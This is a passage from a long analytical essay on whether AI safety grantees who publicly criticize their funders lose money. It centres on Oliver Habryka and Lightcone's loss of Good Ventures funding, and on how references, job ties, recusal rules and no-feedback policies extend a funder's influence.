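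For both organizations, other donors softened the loss considerably, and neither suggested that anything it had said was to blame.

No right-of-center policy group has given a comparable account. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work even slightly right of center. He thought a policy group that engaged with people on the right might lose all its funding. Someone in a senior position replied, "This is false", and gave no details. Habryka objected that a flat denial did not help in a discussion where one side had so much power and so little of the decision was public.

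Other people looked for counter-examples. Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration. In 2021 it had supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. It had also funded a Norwegian think tank's work with conservative politicians, though Habryka considered that irrelevant to American politics. The American Conservative Union grant shows that Open Philanthropy had worked with the right before, but it is weak evidence about AI policy after the June 2024 decision because it came earlier and concerned a different subject. One commenter asked a language model to search the 2024 grants for right-leaning American groups, and it found none. The commenter admitted that the method was rough and that a lack of examples after only a few months proved little.

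Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave a different account. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-center groups working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but that Open Philanthropy had found only a few good opportunities in years of searching. He referred to "the funders we advise", and by then Open Philanthropy was working with donors other than Good Ventures. Muehlhauser and Habryka could therefore both have been partly right, since Good Ventures might have refused a grant that another donor would make on Open Philanthropy's advice. A policy group that had heard only Habryka's account might never have applied.

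### The reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, more than a year after the announcement, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-run prospects) and futurism. For the time being, it would judge these case by case.

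The update did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community. Open Philanthropy did not think the change was huge in practice, because it was increasingly working with other donors and expected it could find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. The amount it directed for other donors in 2025 fits this.

In 2024 Moskovitz insisted that he was responsible for grants no matter who chose them. When he joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, he may have become more comfortable with other people's choices, or he may have relied on donors' right to make the final decision there.

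The reversal suggests that Good Ventures had not permanently banned these topics, but it may have come too late for groups that had already dropped projects or let staff go. Case-by-case decisions also leave applicants unsure of what is acceptable. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this when it said it hoped to develop clearer parameters.

### When no critic is the target

A funder can reduce what people say about a subject without frightening anyone, because researchers will probably publish less about a subject that nobody pays them to study. Good Ventures stopped funding the whole field of wild animal welfare, so Wild Animal Initiative could not have saved its grant by keeping quiet. Its experience is therefore a very good reason for other grantees to look for a second donor, but little reason to censor themselves.

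Grantees have more reason to be careful if they think a funder withdrew because of their associations or the opinions they tolerated, since they can change those. A commenter connected with Manifund and the prediction market Manifold thought that Open Philanthropy had at first found both too hard to understand, and speculated that it later came to see them as a reputational risk, partly because of the speakers at Manifest, a related conference. An organizer who believed the speakers were a factor would have a financial reason to invite safer ones next time.

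*The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (Bedi, 2021) describes a principle, about 70 years old, under which American courts can strike down a restriction on unwanted speech if it also deters related speech that is valuable. The principle doesn't apply to Good Ventures, a private donor that owes nobody a grant, but the reasoning might, since people who are unsure where a boundary lies may keep well away from it. Yet Bedi found that researchers had done little or no empirical work on whether speech is deterred in this way. The courts' acceptance of the idea is therefore weak evidence that it happened among AI safety grantees.

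A small change in belief could be enough to stop a grantee from publishing criticism. The director in the earlier example, with a $200,000 grant and a criticism worth $10,000, will publish as long as the perceived chance of losing the grant is below 5%. Suppose the director had put that chance at 2%, then raised it to 6% after Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community. The expected cost of publishing would rise to $12,000, more than the criticism is worth, so the director would not publish. A director who attributed the exits to limited time would have no reason to change the estimate.

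Grantees had no list of the topics that were out of favour, which probably made the effect worse, whatever its size. Having to guess, they might also avoid related subjects that they could have discussed freely. Moskovitz had chosen to explain less because he expected each explanation to start another argument.

Some people voiced criticism in the discussion under Berger's announcement. Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", though he had already lost funding and so had less to fear. Another critic, writing under a pseudonym, doubted Berger's assurance that staff could still seek other donors for the abandoned topics. This critic cited what former grantees had said but would not identify their sources. A third commenter retracted a complaint about cutting animal work and apologized to Moskovitz and Berger. The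 commenter explained that the complaint had been unkind and not careful enough about the truth, though to an outsider the retraction could easily look like backing down before a powerful donor.

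## What happened to grantees who criticized their funder in public?

Oliver Habryka's case has an unusually full public record. Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, lost its Open Philanthropy funding, and he has said under his own name that his former funder does great harm. The order of events and the treatment of grantees who had kept quiet make it less likely that the funder punished him for his criticism than these two facts alone suggest.

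### The grants of 2023

Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022 and recommended two more grants the following year, totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work.

That other work included grantmaking tools. Lightcone had helped SFF build the software that allocates money on behalf of its Recommenders, and had then started Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka hoped would attract large donors besides Jaan Tallinn. More large donors would have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, so a refusal by Open Philanthropy to fund this work could look self-interested even without any criticism.

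Habryka described the refusal in the discussion under Good Ventures' 2024 announcement. He said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him several times from working on SFF and Lightspeed. He had gathered this mostly from conversations with its staff and people close to them. During his last funding request, about 14 months earlier, he got the strong sense that Open Philanthropy considered this work a waste of time and money. After six months of delays, it told him "out of the blue" that it would fund only LessWrong. It had never asked how much he wanted, and he was still expecting to explain more of his plans. His best guess was that Open Philanthropy had never really considered the idea.

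Habryka experienced the delays and the refusal first-hand, but the staff's low opinion of the work was partly his impression. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. He said they both wanted more diverse funding, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost. He was responding to Habryka's account and did not claim to know what the staff had said.

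There were ordinary reasons to turn the work down. One commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should pay for a system that helped Tallinn, who already wanted to make large donations. Habryka answered that he had wanted money only for development and operations, but conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to think Tallinn was better placed to pay.

Open Philanthropy also had data that favoured LessWrong over the rest of Lightcone. In 2023 it surveyed about 350 people, many of whom it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had influenced them most. About 40 put LessWrong among their top four influences, not counting the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 15 named Lightcone's other work. A funder that trusted these answers might well have kept paying for LessWrong and dropped the rest. But the survey was a poor test of grantmaking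 software, because few people would name it as an influence on their careers.

Open Philanthropy punished Habryka very mildly in 2023, if at all, since it still gave LessWrong and related work $2.59 million. Staff messages citing his criticism as a reason for the exit grant would change this assessment, but he mentions no such messages in his own description of the refusal.

### Did the criticism come before the cut?

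Habryka wrote that the funders' combined portfolio was "quite bad for the world", especially after the 2024 exits. Good Ventures had already announced the exits by then, so his remark cannot have caused them.

Habryka's earlier criticism might have influenced the cuts. Someone in the discussion linked to a recent LessWrong comment in which Habryka had described some of the harm he thought Open Philanthropy caused, and another commenter already thought of him as the one person who was frustrated with Moskovitz. Moskovitz may therefore have known Habryka's opinion of him when he made the cuts. Moskovitz felt attacked afterwards, and told Habryka that he had "a low opinion of our integrity" and seemed to be implying a history of lying. Habryka replied that he did not believe either Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy had a history of lying.

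But Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities also lost support, and neither linked this to anything it had said. Habryka himself said that the rule that excluded Lightcone covered projects that did almost any amount of rationality community building, so it would almost certainly have covered Lightcone even if he had never criticized anyone. Moskovitz might have drawn the rule with Habryka in mind, but the reasons he gave concerned the community's norms and would apply to its less outspoken members too. Habryka's criticism would be a much more plausible cause if a similar organization in the same community that had never criticized Good Ventures had kept its funding.

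In late 2024, Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy staff member who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, wrote that Good Ventures stopped funding the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether, or how much, to keep funding Lightcone. He was not sure what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for the field, and said that many readers who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it one of their best donation opportunities.

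Rose also suspected that extra money for LessWrong would achieve much less than the average dollar had, because users write most of what appears there. He thought LessWrong's returns diminished perhaps three to ten times as steeply as those of many other grantees, though he called this a "very made-up number". He had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects.

This was months after Habryka had called the portfolio harmful, and Rose was still recommending him to other donors. Open Philanthropy lost nothing by recommending Lightcone, but staff who wanted to punish a critic could easily have stayed silent. Rose's account is first-hand evidence about the people who investigated the grants, but it is little evidence of what Moskovitz felt.

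### Replacing the money

Lightcone's financial troubles had begun before Good Ventures left. One of its three largest funders, the FTX Future Fund, disappeared when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy estate then sued Lightcone, which handed over about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers. Tallinn and SFF's parent organization contributed $1.7 million to the settlement. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

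Lightcone shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million, which helped it survive. Habryka later estimated, "extremely roughly", that two thirds of its 2022 funders had dropped out and that another sixth of its former funding would go towards the FTX settlement, leaving only a sixth. Open Philanthropy was responsible for only part of the loss.

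In late 2024, Habryka asked the public for $3 million to fund Lightcone for the next 12 months, when it had about $200,000 in the bank. He wrote that, as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding but could no longer get the donor's money for it. Over the previous six to eight months, Lightcone had cut staff salaries by roughly half on average. Habryka had given up his own salary and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023.

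Over the following year, Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations, almost exactly its spending minus its income from events. Some of this came not from the appeal but from mid-2025 contributions by SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF.

In late 2025 Habryka appealed for donations again. Lightcone had less than a month of funding left, needed about $2 million to continue its existing work in 2026, and hoped for $3 million. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven, its event campus in Berkeley, if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million raised, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25% without the repayment to Tallinn. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still seemed to him to have "some kind of blacklist" on recommending grants to Lightcone.

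Moskovitz has since backed the grant process Lightcone Commons. If Habryka's organization runs it, as the name suggests, then Lightcone survived and Moskovitz, its former donor, is again supporting something it built, which would make a lasting grudge unlikely.

Any fear that the funder would punish a critic's friends did not stop other people from helping. Habryka's list of those who had donated or strongly recommended donating included Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy had also supported.

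### Funders that kept paying

Lightcone also kept some of its funding and gained more. Habryka disagreed with the leadership of the EA movement as well as with Open Philanthropy, yet the EA Infrastructure Fund recommended a grant to Lightcone in 2025, and he remained a fund manager at the LTFF that year. SFF continued to support Lightcone despite his public feud with one of the field's largest donors.

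This is better evidence of tolerance in the field than by the funder he was criticizing, because SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund were not his main targets. Habryka had also helped build SFF's process, and in 2024 he said Lightcone had never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund because his involvement with its parent organization made the conflict of interest too tricky. The people deciding on the 2025 grant probably knew him much better than they knew most applicants. An unknown researcher with the same opinions might have had more trouble getting funded.

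The 2023 grants may be another example. Open Philanthropy renewed most of its support, but this is evidence of how it treated critics only if Habryka was already criticizing it publicly by then. Comparing the dates of his public comments with the dates of the funding decision could show whether he was.

Critics who keep their funding are harder to notice because people rarely write long posts about grants that went ahead as usual. Another commenter on the Good Ventures announcement, discussing how grantees saw Open Philanthropy, mentioned having spent "considerable energy" criticizing it. If that person had a grant and kept it, the case would deserve as much weight as Habryka's. The commenter had also heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise, so there may be many such people.

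### The podcast and the funder's reply

Habryka made his claim about Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation in an interview with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton for the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, released in April 2025. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided", which neither they nor Habryka liked. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they linked to and read aloud at the end. This meant nobody could question Open Philanthropy about its response. The hosts also offered a separate episode to anyone else who wanted to argue with Habryka.

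Refusing to record an episode is weak evidence of hostility, because an employee in conversation may say something about a donor or grantee that they later regret, whereas an organization can check a written statement carefully. Some Open Philanthropy staff were evidently unhappy with how people described its work. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, had complained of a growing number of misconceptions among rationalists and EAs about what its catastrophic-risks team funded and why. One reader asked whether it meant anything that his clarifications did not mention Good Ventures.

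Habryka criticized Open Philanthropy more harshly in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He corrected a listener who had understood him to mean that it would do a fine job if its donor, Good Ventures, did not constrain it. He thought it was doing harm overall even apart from those constraints, although he was much less confident about that. He guessed that it would probably have been good for the world if Holden Karnofsky had continued to run Open Philanthropy.

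He based this partly on how Open Philanthropy had handled the Good Ventures cuts, so at least some of his criticism resulted from the loss of funding. An outsider who saw that Lightcone had a hostile director and no grant, but didn't check the dates, could easily conclude that the criticism had led to the loss of funding.

Another commenter thought the emphasis on reputation was unfair to Moskovitz and collected his earlier remarks about attention, stress and responsibility. Habryka thought those remarks confirmed the broad outline of his own account, and that Moskovitz was uncomfortable with what they implied. On the EA Forum, someone who admitted to knowing little of the background suggested that Moskovitz objected mainly on moral grounds and did not want to support a community that tolerated racist views, regardless of the effect on his reputation. Moskovitz's 2024 comments about not wanting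 to give a platform to people he loathed fit this reading fairly well. They also fit Habryka's, since donors can dislike both an association and its effect on their reputation.

One reader of the transcript called it a self-indulgent complaint and thought it might be enough to explain why the funders had no interest in Lightcone. A funder could reasonably hesitate to work with someone who airs private grievances, but a grantee who criticizes a funder from experience will probably air some. If funders avoid people for this, grantees will learn to keep quiet even though nobody objects to their opinions.

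### Critics of Lightcone

Lightcone has other critics, and a funder could decline to support it because of their objections, regardless of Habryka's opinions of the funder. Mikhail Samin publicly recommended against donating to Lightcone and said he knew people who had donated and regretted it. He accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, and thought that running LessWrong cost much less than Lightcone spent. Habryka reprinted the recommendation in his 2025 fundraising appeal.

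The same appeal quoted someone who valued Lighthaven much more than LessWrong and wanted Lightcone to split into separate organizations. They thought LessWrong's voting system encouraged groupthink and that more writing on the site might even be harmful, because it drew authors away from independent blogs. A funder that agreed would see little benefit in LessWrong's growth.

During the 2024 fundraiser, a potential donor asked whether Lightcone had considered cutting its salaries in half and charging Lighthaven's customers more. They wrote that they were using a pseudonym because "I feel uncomfortable about the questions". Habryka answered that he had already made the pay cuts. The donor thanked him and said they would probably give "some good money".

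The questions were mild and came from someone with money to give. But Habryka ran the forum where they were posted, helped allocate the LTFF's grants, and had built software that SFF used to distribute Tallinn's money. The donor mentioned only discomfort, not fear of losing a grant or a job. Someone who depended on those funds, however, would have had a financial reason to be careful with Habryka, much as Lightcone had with Open Philanthropy.

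### What a handful of cases can support

Comparing the main funding decisions helps to separate the effect of criticism from the effect of a funder leaving a whole area.

| Decision | Earlier public criticism of the funder | Funding afterwards | Reason given | Main alternative to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Lightcone, 2023 | Unclear | $2.59 million, mostly for LessWrong; $370,000 exit grant for other work | No interest in the other work, according to Habryka | Tallinn was better placed to pay; weaker survey results |
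| Good Ventures and Lightcone, 2024 | Probably some, but the best-documented attacks came later | None from Good Ventures | Exit from the area; dislike of the community's norms | The rule also covered quieter groups |
| Good Ventures and Wild Animal Initiative, 2024 | None that it linked to the decision | Existing grant paid in full, then nothing | Exit from the area | Not a case of criticism |
| Good Ventures and Rethink Priorities, 2024 | None that it linked to the decision | No further support for work on wild animals and invertebrates | Exit from the area | Not a case of criticism |
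| SFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Lightcone, 2025 | Extensive, but mostly of another funder | New support from both | They rated its work highly, according to Habryka | Not a loss; familiarity with Habryka may have helped |

A loss of funding is good evidence of retaliation only if the grantee would probably have kept the money by staying quiet. As an illustration, suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Good Ventures wanted to punish Habryka, and that if it did, it would certainly have cut off Lightcone. If Good Ventures had dropped only one in ten comparable groups, learning that Lightcone was among them would raise the outsider's estimate to about 71%. But if it dropped every comparable group, Lightcone would have lost its funding either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%. People in the field reported something much closer to the second case.

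The record therefore contains no demonstrated case of retaliation against a critic. It does not rule out that Habryka's earlier remarks influenced a decision that other reasons would also explain, and it contains almost nothing about how Open Philanthropy treated its less prominent critics. Only one critic's case is well documented, which is too few to estimate how often critics face retaliation.

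Lightcone's survival also offers limited reassurance to other grantees. LessWrong had more than four million users in 2025, some rich and many grateful, and Habryka could ask them for money on the front page. A three-person research group that lost half its budget after a similar quarrel would have no such audience. Its director might see that Lightcone quarrelled with the field's largest donor, halved its salaries and came within a month of running out of money, and assume the quarrel caused the financial trouble without checking which came first.

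## How do references, jobs and friendships extend a funder's influence?

A grantee who offends a funder may lose other opportunities as well as that funder's money. The people who decide on AI safety grants also give one another references, recommend people for jobs, and sometimes share offices or homes with the people they assess. A busy grantmaker who doesn't know an applicant asks someone they trust for an opinion. That person may also be hiring staff, choosing fellows or deciding whom to invite to a conference, and will probably remember what they told the grantmaker. The applicant may then miss a fellowship and a job as well as the grant, without learning that the same person's opinion affected all three decisions.

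Grantmakers themselves have described most of these links. But nobody has publicly traced a hostile remark from a failed application to a lost job, so the whole chain is an inference.

### How grantmakers check an applicant

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes grantmakers' work in detail. 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving, where the guide's writer used to work. Applicants have a reason to present themselves well, so grantmakers also talk to neutral experts and to people who have worked closely with the applicants. They must then decide what to do with anything bad they hear. The guide gives an example, based on several real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their subordinates, but who has since had anger management training and seems to get along with their new team. Grantmakers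 can rarely settle such questions by calculation, and mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants.

Longview Philanthropy advises major donors. According to its job description *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, its grantmakers estimate a grant's impact partly by talking to colleagues and experts, and they go to conferences to meet more experts.

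Asking around saves time, and grantmakers have too little of it. A single call for proposals can attract 500 projects, and at two hours each, one person would need about six months just to read them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work for a year or two, though his team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) recalled that plausible proposals regularly failed or waited too long during his two and a half years at Coefficient, mostly because nobody had time to assess them.

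One recommender in an earlier SFF round, which allocated $9.6 million, later said that recommenders often relied on impressions they already had, and that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. By this account, applicants benefited greatly if a recommender knew them or trusted someone who did, and vaguely expressing doubt about an applicant's competence could do considerable damage.

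### How many people make these grants?

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million.

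Manifund's figures from summer 2026 add up to about 109 full-time staff at eleven funders, including 70 at Coefficient, 13 at Longview, and eight each at SFF and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit. These figures are also best guesses, and they probably include people who support grantmaking but don't judge applications. By either count, there are few enough grantmakers that many of them could know one another.

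In mid-2025, the head of a small advocacy group posted an earlier census on the EA Forum with more detail on grantmakers' backgrounds. He used public profiles to classify about 30 grantmaking posts at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF, including some that Longview had not yet filled. After giving partial credit for mixed careers, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political advocates. He could not include SFF's anonymous recommenders. The funders had also turned his group down, which gave him an interest in showing that they lacked political experience. But if he is roughly right, an applicant whom researchers tend to dislike will find few grantmakers with a different outlook.

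Grantmakers at different funders also discuss their current work with one another so that they can advise each other on grants, according to Hazell. 80,000 Hours tells prospective grantmakers that other funders may have had good reasons not to fund a project, and that part of the job is to find out whether they did. One funder's refusal can therefore count against an applicant elsewhere, even if the next grantmaker tries to judge the project independently.

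### Jobs, offices and homes

Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grants. Grantmakers also advise grantees on strategy, introduce people who might work together and suggest candidates for important jobs. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of headhunting, especially for board seats. Another grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organization.

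Grantees presumably welcome this help. But a grantmaker who thinks badly of a critic can harm the critic's career just by leaving their name off a list of candidates, and neither the critic nor the employer will know.

People also carry their opinions from one employer to another. Hazell left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, where he now works on grantmaking strategy. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient described giving seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organization. Others, such as some alumni of the MATS training program for AI safety researchers, join AI companies. Open Philanthropy first supported MATS with $250,000 in 2019, when the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni make up a meaningful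 part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, so a researcher's fellow trainee may later be a referee or an employer.

Oliver Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, provided MATS with office space, at one point for free. In Lightcone's 2024 fundraising appeal, he said he wanted to pick the best people from events and fellowships at its Lighthaven campus and build a community of longer-term residents. Lightcone then supported about six people there on a permanent basis, including John Wentworth, whose grant recommendation SFF withdrew in 2026. Under such a plan, someone who is never invited to the events has less chance of a residency later.

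Access to the campus is also worth money. Lightcone asked organizers it already knew how much they would pay at most, then charged them halfway between that amount and the extra cost of hosting the event. On average, they valued an event at about twice that cost. An organizer whose event cost Lightcone $100,000 and was worth $200,000 to them would pay $150,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. There is no evidence that Lightcone has ever refused a critic, but an organizer who feared a refusal would see speaking out as risking that $50,000.

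Some of these people also live together. A donor who gave Lightcone $5,000 disclosed in the comments that two of their housemates worked there, and that the donor would be sad and slightly inconvenienced if the housemates lost their jobs. The donor didn't think this had influenced the gift much. A grantmaker in the same house would have a similar reason to hope Lightcone survived, but would also know far more about it than most strangers.

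These ties give influence to critics of funders as well as to funders. Habryka was once an SFF recommender, and for about five years he spent 10% to 20% of his time on the LTFF's grants. According to Manifund, he announced a grant process called Lightcone Commons in 2026. While planning it, he told Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, that it might start sooner if it took over applications already sent to the LTFF and SFF. This would save applicants work, but an applicant who had quarrelled with Habryka might prefer to keep the processes separate.

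In the same conversation, Habryka claimed that many EAs strongly endorse Longview because they worry that its donors' money would otherwise not go to charity. If so, their praise is preference falsification. But he was inferring their motives, and he was about to start a rival way for donors to give.

### What SFF's recusals cost Lightcone

When a grantmaker is friends with an applicant, the usual remedy is recusal, meaning the grantmaker takes no part in the decision. SFF applies this rule strictly. Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal that, historically, about half of SFF's recommenders could not recommend money for Lightcone because of such conflicts. He and his colleagues were friends with many of the people SFF tended to recruit. He believed the recusals substantially reduced Lightcone's funding.

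He made this rough estimate in an appeal for donations and did not put a dollar figure on the loss. But the recommender from the earlier round, who also had to stand aside and was not sure it was necessary, also thought Lightcone had lost a decent amount of money as a result. In that round, recommenders declared their conflicts and the group voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or allocate money to the applicant.

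Recusals lower an applicant's chance of funding under SFF's method because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get it funded. Suppose each of six recommenders independently has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about an organization. The chance that at least one is enthusiastic is about 88%, but it falls to about 66% if three recuse themselves. The real loss could be larger because friends often know an organization's work best, although they are also the most likely to overrate it.

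If Habryka's figure is roughly right, about half of the people SFF recruited for their relevant knowledge were too close to Lightcone to judge its application, which shows how closely connected this part of the field is. Lightcone is an extreme case, since hosting people is much of what it does. A new research group would probably have far fewer friends among the recommenders, so it would lose less to recusals but also have fewer people to vouch for it.

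Other funders have been more flexible. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* acknowledged that many of the funder's staff were involved in, or had close personal ties to, organizations and communities that benefited from its grants. Staff who investigated grants had to list family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others, and update the list at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers then decided whether the investigator should disclose the tie to those approving the grant, have someone independent review it or stand aside. They considered how strong the conflict was and whether anyone else could reasonably do the work.

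The LTFF faced the same choice with a much smaller staff. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, posted a draft of its conflict-of-interest rules. A fund manager later described norms under which managers would definitely stand aside if the applicant was a romantic partner, very likely if they were a colleague or housemate, and probably if they were a close friend. But the conflicted manager may be the only one who understands the proposal, in which case the others must take that manager's word or risk missing a good grant. In one example from the fund, a manager who was close friends with an applicant stood aside from the decision but still gave an opinion, much as an outside referee would.

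Such rules are also better suited to preventing favouritism than hostility. Open Philanthropy's list named friends and mentors, but not people an investigator had quarrelled with. A general clause about other interests might have covered a grudge, but only if the investigator recognized and reported it. Recusal could even leave a critic worse off, because friends who might have defended them would have to step aside, while someone who disliked them could stay.

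### When the losses arrive together

In the earlier example, a director with $200,000 from three equal funders could offend one and keep two thirds of the income, but only if the other two ignored the quarrel. Suppose the director values a criticism at $10,000 and sees a 10% chance that the offended funder will withdraw. The expected loss is $6,667 if the others take no notice, so the director publishes, but it rises to $20,000 if they would always follow, and then the director keeps quiet. A 25% chance that each of them would follow is enough to raise the expected loss to $10,000.

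A referee who works for none of the funders can also link them. Suppose criticism has a 20% chance of making a referee give a bad opinion, and a funder who hears that opinion withdraws 80% of the time. The three funders might each consult a different referee or all consult the same one.

| | Three separate referees | One shared referee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Chance of losing at least one funder | 41% | 20% |
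| Chance of losing all three | 0.4% | 10% |

The expected loss is the same, but with a shared referee the organization is 25 times as likely to lose everything. It is also half as likely to lose anything, because there is only one person to offend.

Nobody has measured how often AI safety funders consult the same people. SFF kept supporting Lightcone after Good Ventures stopped, which suggests that funders don't simply follow one another. But by mid-2025, all five funders in the staff census had turned down the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group whose director compiled the census. The group stopped operating because it could no longer pay its staff.

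Outside opinion played some part in this. One SFF recommender admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said, and Macroscopic had consulted its grantmaking advisers. It is not known whether any of these people advised more than one funder. The funders also gave different reasons. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political skills, while an LTFF manager worried that its public message did not clearly separate the most extreme dangers of AI from more ordinary ones. The funders may have reached the same decision independently. The director's long public criticism of them seems to have come afterwards.

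### Warnings and penalties

Funders have good reasons to ask other people about applicants. Applicants who bullied the staff of their last project will not say so in a written application, and former colleagues may say so only in private. Hazell found that most of the people he dealt with were relatively honest, but he warned that there were grifters. If grantmakers ignored what others knew, they would waste more money and put more people under bad managers.

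References can also help applicants with a short track record. When Open Philanthropy first supported MATS, a grantmaker could not have learned much from its record, so the opinion of someone who knew the organizers would have been especially useful. Habryka told Chen that rich people, too, can hardly avoid relying on someone they already know when they choose a person to give their money away for them, because they need to be sure that person won't take some of it.

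A referee's warning is justified if it concerns conduct or ability that would matter to the project whatever the applicant's opinions. For example, a referee could warn that an applicant misreported how they spent their last grant, if that is true. An unfair post about the referee's funder would justify a warning only if it was dishonest in a way that casts doubt on the applicant's research. Referees can check by asking themselves whether they would say the same about someone who had behaved identically but agreed with the funder.

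Many real warnings are harder to classify. The 80,000 Hours guide reports that grantmakers often say someone would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". This is a sensible concern about a prospective lobbyist and mostly irrelevant to a mathematician, but it could also be a polite way to reject someone whose views the speaker finds embarrassing. "Hard to work with" might describe a person who humiliates colleagues or one who keeps pointing out that the strategy is wrong, and a referee who has experienced either behavior may not distinguish between them.

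A grantmaker can usually learn more by asking what happened, whether the referee saw it and whether the referee has any stake in the outcome. Three funders who all heard a story from the same person have only one piece of evidence. The applicant is often the only person who could correct a mistake, but may never learn that anyone raised a concern. Habryka could reprint Mikhail Samin's public recommendation against donating to Lightcone and let potential donors judge it, but an applicant cannot do the same with a remark made in a private call.

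## How do grantees learn what a funder wants?

Grantees can seldom just ask a funder whether criticism will cost them money, so they have to work it out from published criteria, rejection letters and what they hear about other people's applications. AI safety funders publish a fair amount about the projects they want, but they rarely tell applicants why they rejected a particular proposal.

### What funders tell applicants

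Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, open in 2025, listed six criteria, including the applicant's track record, a plausible account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk, and "strategic judgment". Applicants were to spend no more than an hour on a first expression of interest. Open Philanthropy planned to reply to everyone, but usually without feedback.

Of the criteria, "strategic judgment" would probably most worry an applicant who thinks the funder's strategy is wrong. Open Philanthropy explained it as making well-considered decisions under uncertainty, reasoning openly and paying attention to scale, none of which requires agreement with the funder. It also expected many strong applicants to disagree substantially with most of its AI staff. But it added that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances. An applicant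 could reasonably take this as advice to read the funder's essays, or as a hint to echo them.

Coefficient Giving kept the no-feedback rule after it changed its name. The rule applied to both its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance and its forecasting call. The AI governance call closed on 25 January 2026 because staff wanted to spend more of their time finding projects themselves. The forecasting call closed in February.

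The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding. It won't advise anyone on whether their project is suitable, and suggests looking at its past recommendations instead. By default, it keeps its evaluations private. Its Recommenders must at least skim every application that has received a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully. A refusal may therefore mean only that most Recommenders read very little of the application.

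Applicants may not know who read their application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names only the six Recommenders who agreed to be named. The people who approve Speculation Grants can also stay anonymous. Anonymity protects evaluators from lobbying and from the resentment of people they refuse, but an applicant who has publicly attacked someone in the field can't tell whether that person was among the evaluators. Applicants also can't always tell whether the donor, who has the final say, changed the grant amount.

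Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund told rejected applicants that it had too many applications to give further feedback, although its managers offered some to applicants who particularly interested them. The fund was more open about its general standards. In *The grant decision boundary*, it listed grants it had narrowly made or refused in the previous six months, with the details fictionalized to protect applicants. Donors and applicants could see from the list roughly how good a project had to be, but rejected applicants couldn't learn from it what had gone wrong with their own.

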